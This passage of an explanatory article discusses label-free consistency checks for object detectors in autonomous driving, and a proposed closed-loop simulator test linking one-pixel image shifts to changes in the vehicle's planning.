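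A simplified model shows why agreement can indicate accuracy, and when it fails. If a detector finds an object in each copy independently with probability p, the chance that two copies agree is

p² + (1 − p)²

If a detector finds an object in each copy of an image independently with probability p, its results on two copies agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 0.82 for p = 0.9 and 0.52 for p = 0.6, so the better detector is more consistent. But it is also 0.82 for p = 0.1, because a detector that nearly always misses the object is consistent too. The actual score avoids the extreme case by giving 0 to any pair of copies without matching boxes. However, it averages only over matched boxes, so a detector can miss one of two cars in a copy without lowering the score, as long as the other car's boxes still match.

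Running the detector on nine copies took about 265 milliseconds per image on a data-centre processor, which is far too slow to run on every frame of a 30-frame-per-second video. The method is better suited to checking recorded drives or comparing a new detector with the one it would replace. Manoharan and colleagues mention two other scores that need no labels, the Box Stability Score and the Detection Adaptation Score. Both require access to the detector's internal features and are mainly used to choose between models during development.

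### From a shifted image to the brakes

The link between violations of bounding-box equivariance and accidents is an inference from separate experiments. Manfredi and Wang measured how one-pixel shifts affect detection, but no vehicle acted on the results. Sadeghi and colleagues observed vehicles crashing, but they themselves added the errors to the list of detected objects. Ayerdi and colleagues used mirrored images and a moving vehicle, but their networks did not output bounding boxes.

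A direct test would have to be closed-loop, meaning that the vehicle's actions affect what its camera sees next. A tester could run a scenario in a simulator twice, once normally and once with every camera frame shifted by one pixel before it reaches the detector. In the shifted run, the tester would move the detected boxes back by one pixel before passing them to the planner, which should then brake and steer the same way as in the normal run. The tester would also need to repeat the normal run, because the simulator's results may vary slightly even when nothing is shifted.

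A tester could use PKL to check whether a violation changes the plan, even without a simulator. PKL compares the plan for the detector's boxes with the plan for the true boxes, but the tester could instead compare the plans for the boxes from the original and shifted images. This would need no labels, and it would distinguish losing a car in the vehicle's path from losing one in a car park.
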